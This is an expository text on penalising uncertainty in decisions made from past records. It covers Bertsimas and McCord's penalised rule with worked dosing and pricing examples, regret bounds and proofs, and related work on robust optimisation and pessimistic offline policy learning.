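With one rival, a penalty of one standard error does harm. It prevents some wrong choices of the rival when the rival costs more, lowering regret by 0.136, but raises regret by 0.341 when the rival costs less. With ten rivals, the same penalty lowers regret by 0.617 when the rivals cost more and raises it by only 0.001 when they cost less.

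### Why the number of rivals matters

A single rival's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so comparing it directly with the known cost is unbiased, and any penalty biases it. With ten rivals, the plain rule compares the known cost with the *lowest* of ten estimates, which is on average 1.54 below the rivals' true cost. If the rivals' true cost is 1, the lowest estimate averages −0.54, so the plain rule usually picks a rival over an option that costs 0.

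A penalty of about 1.54 would offset this over-optimism on average. By the formula, this is close to the best penalty for ten rivals, since a penalty of 1.5 gives an average regret of 0.043, less than half that of a penalty of 1 or 2. With 30 rivals, the over-optimism is about 2, and a penalty of 2 lowers average regret from 0.497, hardly better than tossing a coin, to 0.023. With two rivals, a penalty of 1 lowers average regret from 0.159 to 0.147, but a penalty of 2 raises it to 0.355.

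The rivals are equally reliable, so the penalty never changes their order. It only handicaps them as a group, and the right handicap depends on how many rivals there are. The standard error alone doesn't reflect that number, because each rival's standard error is 1 whether there are ten rivals or one.

The same over-optimism is harmless when the rivals are cheaper. Under the plain rule with ten rivals, expected disappointment is about 1.4 if the rivals are more expensive and 1.5 if they are cheaper. But expected regret is 0.82 when they are more expensive and practically zero when they are cheaper, because luck then only makes a good option look even better.

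The result also depends on the errors being independent. If all ten estimates had the same error, the ten rivals would be equivalent to one, and the penalty would raise average regret from 0.159 to 0.261 or 0.421.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how likely each of the two states is. With a single rival, a penalty of one standard error lowers average regret only if the chance that the rival is more expensive exceeds about 72%. With ten rivals, a penalty of two standard errors helps as long as that chance exceeds about 18%, and a penalty of one helps in nearly every case.

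In this example, anyone who knew about the two states could identify the true one from the known option's cost. Lowering every cost by 1 in the state with cheaper rivals removes this clue, so that the known option costs 0 in both states and the rivals cost 1 or −1. Both rules depend only on differences between totals, so the choices and all the regret figures stay the same.

Even then, neither rule makes the best use of the data. A decision maker who knew that the ten rivals shared one true cost could average their estimates, which would reduce the standard error from 1 to about 0.32. Choosing a rival only if that average was below 0 would give an average regret of about 0.0008. The penalty corrects for picking the lowest estimate, but it doesn't use the other nine to estimate the rivals' common cost.

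## How the penalised rule is computed

In the examples so far, each option had its own records, with an average cost and a standard error. But in practice, a weekly dose can be any number of milligrams, no two patients are alike, and the clinic may never have given the dose it is considering to a patient like the present one. Bertsimas and McCord show how to compute an estimate, a width and a bias bound in such cases.

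### Prediction by weighted average

Record i contains the circumstances xᵢ, decision zᵢ and outcome yᵢ of a past case. The decision maker has to choose z for a new case with circumstances x. A known function c(z; y) gives the cost of decision z when the outcome is y. In the pricing problem, for example, the outcome is demand and the cost is minus the revenue, so an analyst can use the demand from an old record to calculate the revenue at a new price.

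The method has four steps:

1. Fit a predictive model to the records, with both the circumstances and the decision as inputs.
2. For a candidate decision z, take from the model a weight qᵢ for each record. The weights add up to 1, and the estimated cost is the weighted average μ̂(z) = Σ qᵢ c(z; yᵢ).
3. Compute V(z) = Σ qᵢ²σᵢ² and B(z) = Σ qᵢdᵢ. Here σᵢ² is the variance of the cost in a case like record i, and dᵢ is the distance between record i and the new case, counting differences in both circumstances and decision.
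4. Choose the z with the lowest μ̂(z) + λ₁√V(z) + λ₂B(z).

The width is therefore λ₁√V and the bias bound is λ₂B. Setting both multipliers to zero gives the plain rule.

V is the variance of the estimate. If m records share the weight equally and each has variance σ², V is σ²/m, the square of the usual standard error. Unequal weights make V larger. If the model uses 100 records but gives half the weight to one and splits the other half evenly among the other 99, V is about σ²/4, the same as with four equally weighted records.

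B is the average distance from the new case to the records behind the estimate. A single record of an identical patient on the same dose gives a B of zero but a large V, while a thousand records of much heavier patients give a small V but a large B.

### A tree with two leaves

A *regression tree* uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort records into groups called leaves. For a new case, it predicts the average of the leaf that the case falls into. Each of the N records in that leaf has weight 1/N, and all other records have weight zero.

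The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the tree splits patients only by whether their dose is above 42 mg. One leaf holds the clinic's 400 patients on 35 mg, half of whom weigh 60 kg and half 80 kg. The other holds the 16 patients on 50 mg, half of whom weigh 80 kg and half 100 kg. A difference of 10 kg in body weight or 10 mg in dose counts as one unit of distance. A single patient's cost has a standard deviation of 20 points, λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 1.

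The new patient weighs 60 kg. On 35 mg, half the records are at distance 0 and half at distance 2, so B is 1. On 50 mg, the distances are 2 and 4, so B is 3.

| Dose | Records | Estimate | V | λ₁√V | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mg | 400 | 7 | 400/400 = 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 mg | 16 | 5 | 400/16 = 25 | 10 | 3 | 18 |

The penalised rule selects 35 mg. For a 100 kg patient, the two values of B swap and the totals become 12 and 16, so the rule still selects 35 mg, but by a smaller margin.

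If there were 64 records on 50 mg instead of 16, with the same average cost and mix of body weights, the width for that dose would fall from 10 to 5. The lighter patient's totals would then be 13 for 50 mg and 10 for the other dose, and the heavier patient's would be 11 and 12, so only the heavier patient would get 50 mg. The plain rule would give both patients 50 mg, because this tree does not split on body weight.

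The bias term also determines which dose is chosen within a leaf. The tree predicts the same cost for 25 mg and 35 mg, with the same V, so the two doses tie under the plain rule. Bertsimas and McCord used the mean of the tied doses in their tests of an unpenalised tree. Nobody in the records took 25 mg, and for the lighter patient B is about 1.6 at that dose, compared with 1 at 35 mg. The penalised rule therefore chooses 35 mg.

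The bias term B matters even more in the pricing problem. Predicted demand is constant within a leaf, so predicted revenue rises with the price up to the leaf's edge. B pulls the choice back towards prices that the shop has charged.

### What the method assumes

Under the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, patients with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, whichever dose they received. The outcomes of those who took 50 mg therefore indicate what would happen to the others on that dose.

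The weights must also be independent of the outcomes, a condition that Bertsimas and McCord call honesty. An ordinary regression tree violates it because the tree is built by using the outcomes to separate low costs from high ones. It might put eight patients who happened to do well on 50 mg in a separate leaf. That leaf's average cost would be too low, for the same reason that the lowest of several estimates tends to be. The formula for V would also be wrong, since it treats the weights as fixed.

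An honest tree either forms its leaves without using the outcomes, or forms them from one part of the records and computes the averages from another. The second approach leaves fewer records for the averages, which makes every width larger.

To bound the bias, Bertsimas and McCord assume that costs change smoothly, meaning that the true costs of two cases differ by at most a fixed number L times the distance between them. With honest weights, the estimate equals, on average, the weighted average of the past cases' true costs. The true cost of past case i is within Ldᵢ of the new case's true cost, so the bias is at most Σ qᵢLdᵢ, which is L × B.

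Setting λ₂ = L therefore makes the second penalty an upper limit on the bias. In the example, this assumes that a 10 kg difference in body weight changes the expected cost by at most 1 point. If a kidney problem made a dose suddenly dangerous, the assumption would fail and the limit would be too small.

The distance also depends on how the analyst scales each characteristic. In the warfarin test, Bertsimas and McCord scale each patient's 99 characteristics to contribute equally, so an irrelevant one can add as much to the distance as body weight or a relevant gene.

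The remaining conditions are technical ones used to prove the regret bound. Costs must lie between −1 and 1, which the clinic can arrange by dividing its points by 100. The set of possible circumstances and decisions must be bounded, and no single record may have too much weight. A tree meets the last condition if every leaf has a minimum number of records.

### The linear version

Instead of averaging similar cases, an analyst can assume that the cost is a linear function of the circumstances and the decision, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Let A be a table with one row per record, listing that record's circumstances and decision, and let x now stand for the same list for the new case with a candidate decision filled in. *Least squares*, the standard way to fit such a function, gives coefficients β̂ and an estimated cost of xᵀβ̂. The standard error of this estimate is

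σ√(xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x)

and the width is λ₁ times that. If the linear model is correct, the estimate is unbiased, so Bertsimas and McCord set λ₂ to zero.

When dose is the only input besides a constant, the expression under the root at dose z is 1/n + (z − z̄)²/S. Here n is the number of records, z̄ is the average recorded dose and S is the sum of squared differences between the recorded doses and z̄. The width grows as z moves away from the average.

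Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 records have an average dose of 35 mg and a standard deviation of 5 mg, so S is 2,500, and that σ is 20 points. The standard error is then 2 points at 35 mg, 6.3 at 50 mg and 12.2 at 65 mg.

Now suppose the fitted cost falls by 0.2 points for each extra milligram. The plain rule selects the highest dose allowed, however far it is from any dose in the records. With λ₁ = 2, the penalised rule selects about 36.3 mg, where one more milligram would add as much to the width as it takes off the estimate. If the fitted cost fell by more than 0.8 points per milligram, the penalised rule would also select the highest dose, because the width never grows faster than that.

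The tree and linear versions use the same V. A least-squares prediction is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, and the sum of its squared weights is xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x. But some of these weights can be negative, and the regret bound assumes nonnegative weights, so it does not cover the linear version.

The width allows for errors in the slope of the line but not for a true relation that curves. The cost of warfarin curves with the dose, because too little and too much are both harmful. Ridge and lasso regression, which pull coefficients towards zero, give biased estimates even when the true relation is linear. Bertsimas and McCord still set λ₂ to zero for both methods to keep the computation manageable.

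### Finding the best decision

A clinic choosing among a few doses can compute the total for each and compare the results. A shop that sets five prices at once cannot try every combination, so it needs a total that a computer can minimise efficiently. Usually, the problem must be *convex*, which means any decision that is better than all its neighbours is also the best overall.

A tree divides the problem into one piece per leaf. The weights are fixed within each leaf, and so is V if the costs are equally variable. B is a weighted sum of distances, so it is convex. If the cost function and the set of allowed decisions are also convex, a standard solver can find the best decision in each leaf. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the decision maker then takes the best of the resulting decisions.

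The linear version is a *second-order cone problem*, which means minimising a linear function plus the length of a vector. Commercial solvers handle such problems well, even when some decisions must be whole numbers.

The rule is harder to compute for other models. A random forest averages many trees, so its weights change wherever any tree has a boundary. Bertsimas and McCord adjust one decision variable at a time until nothing improves, and repeat this from several random starting points, though this may miss the best decision. They advise against many kernel methods, which give more weight to closer records, because the problems become too difficult to solve with more than two or three decision variables.

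### Penalising variance when every option has the same data

Bertsimas and McCord trace the idea of penalising uncertainty back to Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. In that setting, an analyst can compute the loss of every option on each of the same n observations, as when comparing formulas for predicting house prices on one set of sales. Their rule, *sample variance penalisation*, selects the option with the lowest value of

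average loss + λ√(sample variance / n)

Since n is the same for every option, the penalties differ only because some options have more variable losses.

The rule comes from an upper limit on an option's true average loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the classical limit, Hoeffding's inequality, ignores the variance. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, it adds the same 0.039 to every option's average, so it never changes which option is chosen. Maurer and Pontil's limit uses the sample variance, and adds about 0.017 if that variance is 0.01 and 0.052 if it is 0.25.

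Rejecting the more variable of two options with equal averages needs a justification, since its estimate may be too high as easily as too low. The justification relies on particular cases. If the best option has no variance, the penalised rule's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and there is an example of this kind in which the unpenalised rule's regret shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

### Planning for the worst case

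*Robust optimisation* gives the same formula without starting from probabilities. The decision maker specifies a set of values that an unknown quantity could take, then chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If a cost could be anywhere between μ̂ − p and μ̂ + p, its worst case is μ̂ + p, the estimate plus the penalty.

The linear version of the penalised rule is also a robust optimisation problem. Suppose the true coefficients could lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around β̂, shaped by AᵀA so that it is narrow in the directions the records cover well. The highest possible cost of x is then xᵀβ̂ + λ₁σ√(xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x), where λ₁ sets the size of the ellipsoid. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys such results, including Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's theorem that linear problems with ellipsoidal uncertainty can be rewritten as second-order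 cone problems.

The shape of the set affects how cautious the rule is. Suppose a cost is 3 times one coefficient plus 4 times another, and each coefficient could be off by up to 1. If both could be off by the full amount at once, the worst case adds 7 to the cost. If the two errors must lie within a circle of radius 1, the worst case adds 5.

*Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (Patel and Tewari, 2026), for example, studies engineering designs chosen with neural networks that approximate the equations of physics. It builds the set by *conformal prediction*, which measures the model's errors on cases held back from training. With 100 such cases and a target of 90%, the set for a new case contains every value whose distance from the prediction is no more than the 91st smallest error. The set contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution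 of the errors, provided that the new case comes from the same source as the others.

This approach suits problems in which the decision does not affect the unknown quantity. A driver's choice of route, for example, hardly changes the traffic, so one set of possible traffic conditions can be used to compare all the routes. But a dose does affect the outcome, so each dose needs its own limit. A conformal set covers the actual value, not its average. If that value is random, as traffic is, the set stays wide however much data there is, so the rule guards against bad luck as well as poor estimates.

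### The same width with the opposite sign

Rules for exploration compute much the same width but subtract it from the cost. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the width for fixed data as √(2 log(4K/δ)/N), where K is the number of options, N is the number of records for the option and δ is the accepted chance of error. The formula assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The clinic has two doses and a standard deviation of 20 points, so with δ = 0.05 the width is about 3.2 standard errors, or 3.2 points for 35 mg and 15.9 for 50 mg.

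Adding these widths to the estimates gives 10.2 and 20.9, so the penalised rule selects 35 mg. Subtracting the widths gives 3.8 and −10.9, so an exploration rule would select 50 mg. The two rules differ most for an option with no records, whose width is infinite. The penalised rule never selects it if any other option has records, while the exploration rule selects it first.

### Penalising a whole policy

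Bertsimas and McCord's method chooses separately for each patient. An alternative is to compare whole *policies*, such as "50 mg for patients over 90 kg and 35 mg for everyone else", and penalise a policy more when the records give a less reliable estimate of its average result.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) applies the penalised rule to the logs of online systems. Suppose an old system showed a certain advert to one visitor in 25, and a new policy would show it to everyone. Each record of that advert then gets a weight of 25, and every other record gets a weight of zero. These weights give an unbiased but highly variable estimate of the new policy's cost. Swaminathan and Joachims limit the largest weights, which introduces some bias, and select the policy with the lowest value of estimated cost + λ√(variance / n).

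The method requires knowing how likely the old system was to make each decision it made. A website can log these probabilities, but the probability that a doctor prescribes a given treatment is not known. Bertsimas and McCord's method does not require these probabilities.

Swaminathan and Joachims also point out that the penalty can fail when all costs are positive. A policy that shows only adverts missing from the log gives every record a weight of zero. Its estimated cost and sample variance are then both zero, so it gets the best possible score and no penalty. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by shifting costs to run from −1 to 0, which makes zero the worst possible estimate. The width in a penalised rule must therefore reflect missing data, which the sample variance alone may not do.

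*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses values instead of costs. It selects the policy π that maximises the estimated value minus an error bound R(π). The penalty R(π) is infinite if the policy prescribes an action that the old system would never have taken in some of the recorded cases.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) keeps that penalty finite. Its R(π) has two parts that resemble the width and the bias bound. The first accounts for random error and grows when the old system rarely did what the policy prescribes. The second is the share of recorded cases in which the old system would never have done what the policy prescribes. If 100 of 1,000 recorded patients had no chance of receiving the 50 mg dose that a policy prescribes for them, the second part is 0.1.

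The method estimates the whole distribution of results under each policy, not just the average, so it also works for risk-averse goals. A policy's score is its estimated performance minus L × R(π), where L measures how sensitive the goal is to errors in the estimated distribution. For example, L is 20 times as large for an average over the most extreme 5% of results as for the ordinary average, because the 5% average depends on far fewer records.

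The computed penalty can be far too large to be useful with a modest amount of data. For example, if the old system assigned two treatments by coin toss, and we use the simplest class of policies and 95% confidence, the formula for R(π) gives about 1.35 with 1,000 records, although the error it bounds can never exceed 1. With 100,000 records it gives about 0.16.

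## The regret bound and its proof

The main argument for the penalised rule is an upper limit on its regret. If each option's estimated cost differs from its true cost by no more than its penalty, the rule's regret is at most twice the best option's penalty, however unreliable the other estimates are. The plain rule has a similar limit, but that limit also depends on how reliable the lowest estimate is.

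### Three steps

There are finitely many options, and p(i) is again the whole penalty for option i, its width plus its bias bound. We assume that the interval from μ̂(i) − p(i) to μ̂(i) + p(i) contains the true cost μ(i) for every option at once. The penalised rule chooses the option î with the lowest total μ̂(i) + p(i).

1. The chosen option's interval contains its true cost, so μ(î) ≤ μ̂(î) + p(î).
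2. No option has a lower total than the chosen one, so μ̂(î) + p(î) ≤ μ̂(i*) + p(i*).
3. The best option's interval contains its true cost, so μ̂(i*) ≤ μ(i*) + p(i*).

Joining the three gives μ(î) ≤ μ(i*) + 2p(i*), or

regret ≤ 2p(i*)

The bound does not depend on the chosen option's own penalty, p(î). Regret is the sum of disappointment, the estimate gap and the best option's error. Disappointment is at most p(î), the best option's error is at most p(i*), and by step 2 the estimate gap is at most p(i*) − p(î), so p(î) cancels when the three bounds are added. A poorly documented option may cost far more than estimated, but the rule picks it only if its estimate is low enough to offset its larger penalty.

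The clinic's penalties, set at two standard errors, were 3 points for 35 mg and 13 for 50 mg. The true cost of 35 mg, 8, lies within its interval of 4 to 10, and the true cost of 50 mg, 11, lies within its interval of −8 to 18. The bound is therefore 2 × 3 = 6 points, and the actual regret is zero.

The factor of two covers the case where the best option's estimate is too high by its full penalty, p(i*). Steps 1 and 2 alone show that regret is at most the best option's total minus its true cost, which is the form Jiang and Xie use. For the clinic, this bound is 10 − 8 = 2 points. In general, it equals p(i*) plus the error in the best option's estimate, and that error averages zero if the estimate is unbiased.

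### When the best option has few records

Steps 2 and 3 would work equally well with any other option in place of i*. If Δ(i) is the amount by which option i costs more than the best one, then

regret ≤ the minimum over i of [Δ(i) + 2p(i)]

This stronger form follows from a theorem by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. It helps when the best option is poorly documented. If 50 mg had a true cost of 4, it would be the best dose, and the weaker bound, 2p(i*), would be 26 points. But 35 mg would cost only 4 points more and has a penalty of 3, so the stronger bound would be 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 points. The penalised rule's actual regret would be 4 points.

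The theorem itself covers any rule that gives each option a score and picks the lowest. In terms of costs, it limits regret to the sum of two quantities:

- the minimum over i of Δ(i) plus the amount by which option i's score exceeds its true cost;
- the largest amount by which any option's true cost exceeds its score.

Scores that are too high therefore do little harm as long as one good option has a reasonable score, whereas a single score that is far too low can cause a large regret. A valid penalty ensures that no option's score is below its true cost, but it increases overestimation.

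Buckman and colleagues show that regret can reach this limit. Let two options cost 0 and 1, and let both have a score of 0. The limit is then 1, and that is the regret if the tie goes to the dearer option. (Their proof breaks the tie the other way, which would give zero regret and seems to be a slip.)

### The plain rule's guarantee

For the plain rule, steps 1 and 3 stay the same, but step 2 becomes μ̂(î) ≤ μ̂(i*). Nothing cancels, and the result is

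regret ≤ p(i*) + p(î)

At the clinic, the plain rule picks 50 mg, so its regret bound is 3 + 13 = 16 points, while its actual regret is 3. Nobody knows which option will have the lowest estimate before seeing the estimates, so a guarantee given in advance has to use the largest penalty among all the options.

Suppose there are ten options, one with 400 observations and the other nine with 4 each, and each observation has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each of k options has a width of √(2 ln(k/δ)/n), where n is its number of observations, the chance that any estimate is off by more than its width is at most δ. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the width is 3.26/√n, which is 0.16 for the option with 400 observations and 1.63 for each of the others.

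| Best option | Penalised rule's bound | Plain rule's bound |
|---|---|---|
| The one with 400 observations | 2 × 0.16 = 0.33 | 0.16 + 1.63 = 1.79 |
| One of those with 4 | 2 × 1.63 = 3.26 | 1.79 or 3.26, depending on its choice |

The penalised rule's advantage is more than fivefold in the first row but disappears in the second, unless the well-documented option is nearly as good as the best. If that option costs 0.6 more than the best, the stronger form gives the penalised rule a bound of 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93, and the same reasoning gives the plain rule 0.6 + 0.16 + 1.63 = 2.39.

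### The theorems for continuous decisions

Bertsimas and McCord prove a bound of this kind for decisions that can take any value, such as a dose or a list of prices. Their penalty is λ₁√V(z) + λ₂B(z), where V is the variance of the estimate and B the average distance to the records behind it. The bound also depends on the following quantities:

- δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
- 1/γ is the largest weight that any record can have. In a tree, γ is the smallest number of records in a leaf.
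- Γ is the number of regions within which the weights change smoothly. In a tree, these are the leaves.
- α limits how fast the weights change as the decision moves within a region. In a tree it is zero.
- L limits how much the cost changes per unit of distance.
- D is the largest distance between two possible cases.
- m is the number of decision variables, which is one for a dose and five for the shop's prices.

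From these they compute

K = Γ × [9Dγ(α(LD + 1 + √2) + L(3 + √2))]^m

which is the size of a grid of decisions used in the proof. Theorem 1 is the equivalent of intervals that all hold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every decision z satisfies

μ(z) − μ̂(z) ≤ (4/(3γ)) ln(K/δ) + 2√(V(z) ln(K/δ)) + L × B(z)

Theorem 2 is the regret bound. Let z* be the best decision and ẑ the one that the penalised rule selects with λ₁ = 2√(ln(2K/δ)) and λ₂ = L. With probability at least 1 − δ,

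μ(ẑ) − μ(z*) ≤ (2/γ) ln(2K/δ) + 4√(V(z*) ln(2K/δ)) + 2L × B(z*)

The last two terms add up to twice the penalty of the best decision. The first term is the same for every decision, and it shrinks as the smallest leaf grows. V and B appear only at z*, so a poor prediction for some other decision does not loosen the bound. Regret shrinks to zero as the number of records n grows if γ grows at least as fast as some power of n, Γ grows no faster than n, and B(z*) shrinks to zero.

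The guarantee is useless for the clinic's data. Dividing costs by 100, as the theorem requires, lowers L from 1 to 0.01. The smaller of the tree's two leaves has 16 records. If D is 6 and δ is 0.05, K is about 76 and λ₁ is about 5.7, whereas the earlier example used a λ₁ of 2. For the lighter patient, with 35 mg as the best dose, the bound's three terms are 100, 11 and 2 points. Their sum is more than 100 points, the highest cost any dose could have. With at least 400 records in each leaf, the bound would be about 21 points.

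### How the proof works

The proof begins with a single decision and treats the circumstances and decisions in the records as fixed, so that only the outcomes are random. The weights do not depend on the outcomes, so the estimate is a weighted sum of independent quantities. *Bernstein's inequality* limits how far such a sum is likely to stray from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is too low by no more than

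(2/(3γ)) ln(1/δ) + √(2V(z) ln(1/δ))

The square-root term resembles an ordinary width. The other term allows for rare extreme outcomes, which the variance alone does not fully reflect.

Adding the limit on bias, L × B(z), gives a valid bound for one decision that someone fixed in advance.

The rule, however, searches over infinitely many decisions. Bertsimas and McCord place a fine grid of K decisions over the regions, so that every decision is close to a grid point in its own region. Within a region, the true cost, the estimate, V and B all change at a limited rate, so a bound that holds at a grid point also holds for nearby decisions once a small term is added.

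Finally, the *union bound* extends the result to the whole grid. Under this rule, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them fails is therefore at most δ. The constants in Theorem 1 are larger than Bernstein's because the proof must also cover the gaps between grid points.

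### Where the proof allows for selection

The best option does not depend on the errors, so step 3 needs only an ordinary interval for one option. Bertsimas and McCord use this in proving Theorem 2.

The chosen option is different, because the rule picks it partly for the error in its estimate. Suppose ten options have the same true cost and independent normal errors of the same size. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true cost of any given option 5% of the time, but it misses the true cost of the option with the lowest estimate about 22% of the time. Step 1 needs an interval that is valid for whichever option the rule picks. Making all the intervals hold at once achieves this, and it requires wider intervals:

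| Number of options | Width in standard errors, for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 |

The increase is slow because k appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. But some increase is unavoidable if the errors are independent. The lowest of k normal errors is about √(2 ln k) standard errors below zero when k is large, so a fixed width would fail to cover it as k grows.

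For continuous decisions, K replaces k. The number of decision variables is an exponent in K, so the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to that number. With five decision variables instead of one and everything else unchanged, the clinic's λ₁ would rise from 5.7 to 9.5.

The union bound holds however the errors are related, but it makes the widths larger than necessary when the errors are similar. If ten estimates all had the same error, the width for one option would be enough. The clinic's tree contains only two averages, one for each leaf, and the bias bound is not random, so a union over the two leaves would be enough, instead of one over 76 grid points.

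### A smaller bound is not a smaller regret

An upper bound limits how large a rule's regret can be, but the true regret may be far below it. The rule with the lower bound can therefore have the higher regret. For example, suppose that among the ten options with unit noise, the nine with 4 observations share one true cost, which is either 0.6 above or 0.6 below that of the option with 400 observations.

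| Cheaper | Rule | Bound | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option with 400 observations | Penalised | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| The option with 400 observations | Plain | 1.79 | 0.40 |
| The nine with 4 observations | Penalised | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| The nine with 4 observations | Plain | 2.39 | practically 0 |

The penalised rule has the smaller bound in both cases but the smaller regret only when the well-documented option is cheaper. No rule can have regret above 0.6 here, so three of the four bounds are too loose to be informative.

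The same caution applies to the size of the penalty. Buckman and colleagues also study rules that add only a share a of each penalty, with a between 0 and 1. Their bound is then

the minimum over i of [Δ(i) + (1 + a)p(i)], plus (1 − a) times the largest penalty

Raising *a* never increases this bound, because no option's penalty exceeds the largest one, so the bound is at least as low with the full penalty as with a partial one. Buckman and colleagues write that the best *a* generally lies between the extremes, which may well be true of regret but does not follow from the bound. Xiao and colleagues prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal for choices among finitely many options, so the penalised rule's better guarantee does not give it a better worst case over all problems.

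The bound also depends on its assumptions. Bias from unrecorded factors could leave the true cost outside the interval, and the proof would then fail at step 1. V contains the true variances, which an analyst usually has to estimate. Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee can fail with probability up to δ, and it then sets no limit on regret. If the ten options' true costs differ by at most 4, such failures could add up to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to expected regret.

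### The same bound for policies

The three steps do not depend on what the options are, so they also work for whole policies. Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalty R(π) is at least as large as the error for every policy π in the class, regret is at most 2R(π*), where π* is the best policy. They also prove the stronger form of the bound, so the rule does well if any near-optimal policy has good data. Wan and colleagues extend the result to risk-averse goals, with a bound of 2L × R(π*), where L is now the sensitivity of the goal to errors in the estimated distribution.

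A class of policies is often infinite, so the bound can't use the logarithm of the number of options. Both papers use the *Natarajan dimension* instead. This is the largest number of patients for whom one can name two different treatments each, such that the class contains a policy for every way of assigning each patient one of their two treatments. The dimension is 1 for policies that give 50 mg above some body weight and 35 mg below it, because no such policy gives the higher dose to only the lighter of two patients.

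Wan and colleagues' error bound is larger because it allows for selecting a policy from a class. With 1,000 records and two treatments assigned by coin toss, the bound is about 1.35 for every policy in a class of dimension 1, but would be about 0.60 for a single policy fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues use larger constants, and in the same setting their regret guarantee falls below 1, the largest regret possible, only with roughly 28,000 records.

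The advantage over the plain rule is clearer in how the guarantees depend on the data. Jin and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier bound for the plain rule. The earlier bound grows as the old system's rarest action becomes rarer, while theirs depends only on how often the old system chose the action that the best policy prescribes. If doctors gave 35 mg to 99% of every kind of patient and 50 mg to 1%, and 35 mg is best for everyone, the plain rule's bound is about ten times as large as theirs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

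Chen and colleagues use the bound for finitely many options to calculate how many records the penalised rule needs to guarantee a regret of at most ε. The number is proportional to C*/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor that includes the number of options, where C* is 1 divided by the chance that a record concerns the best option. Halving that chance roughly doubles the number of records needed.

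Covering every option well may be impossible when a policy involves many decisions in a row. Suppose a patient makes 20 visits, a doctor chooses between two treatments at each, and every sequence of treatments leads to a different condition. No realistic set of records can cover all of the roughly one million sequences well. Jiang and Xie show that a guarantee for choosing by point estimates depends on the worst-covered policy, whereas a guarantee for the pessimistic rule depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy.

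In such problems an analyst usually can't compute the penalty from a formula, because a policy's coverage depends on how patients' conditions change under it, which is unknown. Jiang and Xie describe a method that instead keeps every model of long-run results that fits the records well enough. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these models and selects the policy with the best score. Checking every policy this way is seldom feasible, so they also present a version that repeatedly finds the least favourable model for the current policy and adjusts the policy in response.

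## Problems in which the plain rule does worse

A smaller regret bound does not guarantee smaller regret, so the case for the penalised rule also needs problems where we can calculate both rules' regret.

### Many rivals with many trials each

Example 1 in Bertsimas and McCord is such a problem. As in the earlier small example, one option has a known cost and the others have noisy estimates. Either the known option costs 0 and the others cost 1 each, or the reverse, with equal probability. But there are now m noisy options with m trials each, so each one's average has a standard error of 1/√m.

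The penalised rule adds λ√(ln m) standard errors to each rival's average and nothing to the known cost. Bertsimas and McCord prove that if λ is at least √2, the ratio of the penalised rule's average regret to the plain rule's tends to zero as m grows.

Expected regret is again the probability of a wrong choice, and the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the rivals are dearer. The plain rule errs if any rival's average is below 0, which requires an error of more than √m standard errors. For large m, the probability of this is at least about √m × e^(−m/2) / (2√(2π)).
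2. The penalised rule errs only if some rival's error exceeds √m + λ√(ln m) standard errors. By the union bound and a standard limit on the tail of the normal curve, the probability is at most √m/√(2π) × exp(−½(√m + λ√(ln m))²).
3. Multiplying out the square turns the exponential into three factors: e^(−m/2), m^(−λ²/2) and exp(−λ√(m ln m)).
4. The third factor is never above 1, so Bertsimas and McCord drop it. With λ at least √2, the second is at most 1/m. Dividing by the plain rule's regret leaves a ratio of at most about 2/m, which tends to zero.
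5. Suppose instead that the rivals are cheaper. The penalised rule then errs only if all m rivals look too expensive at once. For large m, the probability is at most e^(−m²/8), which is negligible next to the plain rule's regret in the other state.

Step 4 drops the factor exp(−λ√(m ln m)). Keeping it gives a ratio of at most about 2m^(−λ²/2) × exp(−λ√(m ln m)). This tends to zero as m grows for any λ above zero, so the theorem holds more widely than stated. With m = 10 and λ = √2, the published bound on the ratio is 0.2, the bound with the factor kept is about 0.0002, and the actual ratio is 0.00007.

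The exact average regrets for λ = √2 are:

| Rivals, and trials of each (m) | Plain rule | Penalised rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.087 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.0095 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.00000028 | 0.00007 |

With two rivals, the penalty does slightly more harm than good. It lowers regret from 0.151 to 0.010 if the rivals cost more, but raises it from 0.006 to 0.165 if they cost less. With three or more rivals, the penalised rule does better than the plain rule.

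However, the values in both columns shrink exponentially, and the theorem concerns only their ratio. The difference between them is largest at m = 4, at about 0.035. At m = 10 the plain rule already loses less than 0.004 on average, so the penalty can't reduce the loss by much.

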